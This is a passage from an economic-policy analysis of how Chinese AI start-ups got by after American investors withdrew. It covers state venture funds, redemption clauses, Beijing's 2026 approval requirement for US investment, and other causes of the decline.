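The AI companies that government funds chose had produced less software than those that private funds chose. By 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their output by 500%, a faster rate than the privately backed companies, but they still produced less in total. Fast percentage growth is easier from a low base. Going from 2 programs to 12 is an increase of 500%, while going from 20 to 60 is an increase of only 200%.

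Government and private funds both invested in 4,115 of the AI companies, and the government fund invested first in 71% of them. The researchers believe that private investors treat government money as a sign that a company is promising. If so, a Chinese city can give a start-up standing, the first benefit on the US Treasury's list, much as a famous American fund can. The order of investment is weak evidence for this, because government funds may invest earlier in a company's life anyway. Stronger evidence is that private investors were more likely to follow when the government fund came from the company's home town, especially when the company had little software to show. A local government might well know something about such a company that outside investors do not.

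### Whether state funds also replace the help

State funds are probably worse at letting a company take risks. Wang writes that they are nominally willing to wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but the local officials who influence their decisions change posts every three to five years and want results before they move. Officials often require a company to invest locally in return for the money.

More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals, including those by private funds, contain a redemption clause. The clause requires the company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if the company misses a target, such as a stock market listing date. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable too. A founder who could lose personal savings over a missed target has good reason to avoid expensive experiments.

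However, governments often have private venture firms manage their money, so a state-funded start-up may still get an experienced adviser. Gary Rieschel, who founded the Shanghai venture firm Qiming, told The China Project that in 2006 it was hard to find even one experienced chief executive in China, but that by 2023 start-ups could usually find a complete management team. Another investor with long experience of China saw little difference between capable investors from Silicon Valley and those from China, Singapore or Europe. Both investors had reason to play down the loss of American capital, but their account fits the history of China's venture industry.

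Technical advice might be harder to replace. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said American venture firms sometimes pay experienced people, including some from OpenAI and DeepMind, to advise their start-ups. Few Chinese funds could offer that. Fist described "fuzzy" and "unstructured" help, such as conversations that lead a company to approach a problem in a particular way. The article names no Chinese start-up that received such advice.

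### Beijing's approval requirement

In April 2026 the Chinese government itself began to restrict American investment. According to Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*, the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies told several private companies, including Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American money in funding rounds unless the government approved it. They also decided that ByteDance should not let existing shareholders sell to Americans without permission. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, and no Chinese official confirmed the report, as The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* pointed out.

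Bloomberg's sources said the aim was to keep American investors from owning stakes in industries important to national security, and that the sale of Manus to Meta had prompted the move. Beijing had also begun to stop companies registered abroad from listing their Chinese businesses in Hong Kong, and StepFun was moving its ownership back to China. *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) reports that new rules in July tightened supervision of Chinese investment abroad.

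These measures suggest that Beijing worried more about losing technology than about running short of money. The ByteDance restriction is the clearest sign, because it covers sales that bring the company no money. Moonshot was trying to raise up to $1 billion at the time, but it could probably find that in China. Regulators evidently thought such companies could do without American investors and any advice they might bring.

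Beijing may still value American capital. Because it requires approval for the investment instead of banning it, it can admit an investor it finds useful. The companies Bloomberg named were also already well known, so the order is weak evidence of how Beijing values American money for a start-up that nobody else wants to fund. In October the commerce ministry urged Washington to halt its plan for wider investment restrictions, which it called discriminatory, according to The Straits Times' *China urges US to halt proposed expansion of outbound investment curbs* (2026). The ministry may have been thinking of other industries, such as biotechnology, or objecting on principle.

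### Other explanations

American investors had good reasons to leave China that were unrelated to American policy. China began cracking down on its internet companies in 2020. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the taxi app DiDi days after DiDi listed in New York. About 18 Chinese venture-backed companies a year listed in the United States between 2018 and 2021, but only three did in 2022, so investors had fewer ways to sell their shares.

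According to Wang, new rules in 2018 restricted the investment products that had been Chinese private funds' largest source of money, just as foreigners were starting to leave. This would make the substitution rate look lower than it would be in better times. The weak economy also discouraged foreign and Chinese investors alike. PitchBook analysts blamed both the economy and tension with Washington for the decline in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

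All of this makes the effect on funding hard to measure. The effect on AI models is even harder to measure because the United States also restricted advanced chips from October 2022, and any slowdown could have come from a lack of investors or a lack of chips. Chinese developers got closer to the frontier despite having fewer of both, so losing American investors cannot have been crippling. It may still have slowed them down, with distillation, open models and state support making up for some of the loss.

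DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, after most of the American money had gone, which is good evidence that a leading developer can now get started without much of it. But American investors may have helped newer Chinese developers indirectly by funding an earlier generation of companies. GGV and Qualcomm's venture arm had backed SenseTime and Megvii, where MiniMax's founder and StepFun's chief scientist used to work.

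The same delay could hide harm from the withdrawal. Even with funding, a laboratory that failed to raise its first round in 2023 might not have built a competitive model until 2027 or later, and its engineers might have started other companies after that.
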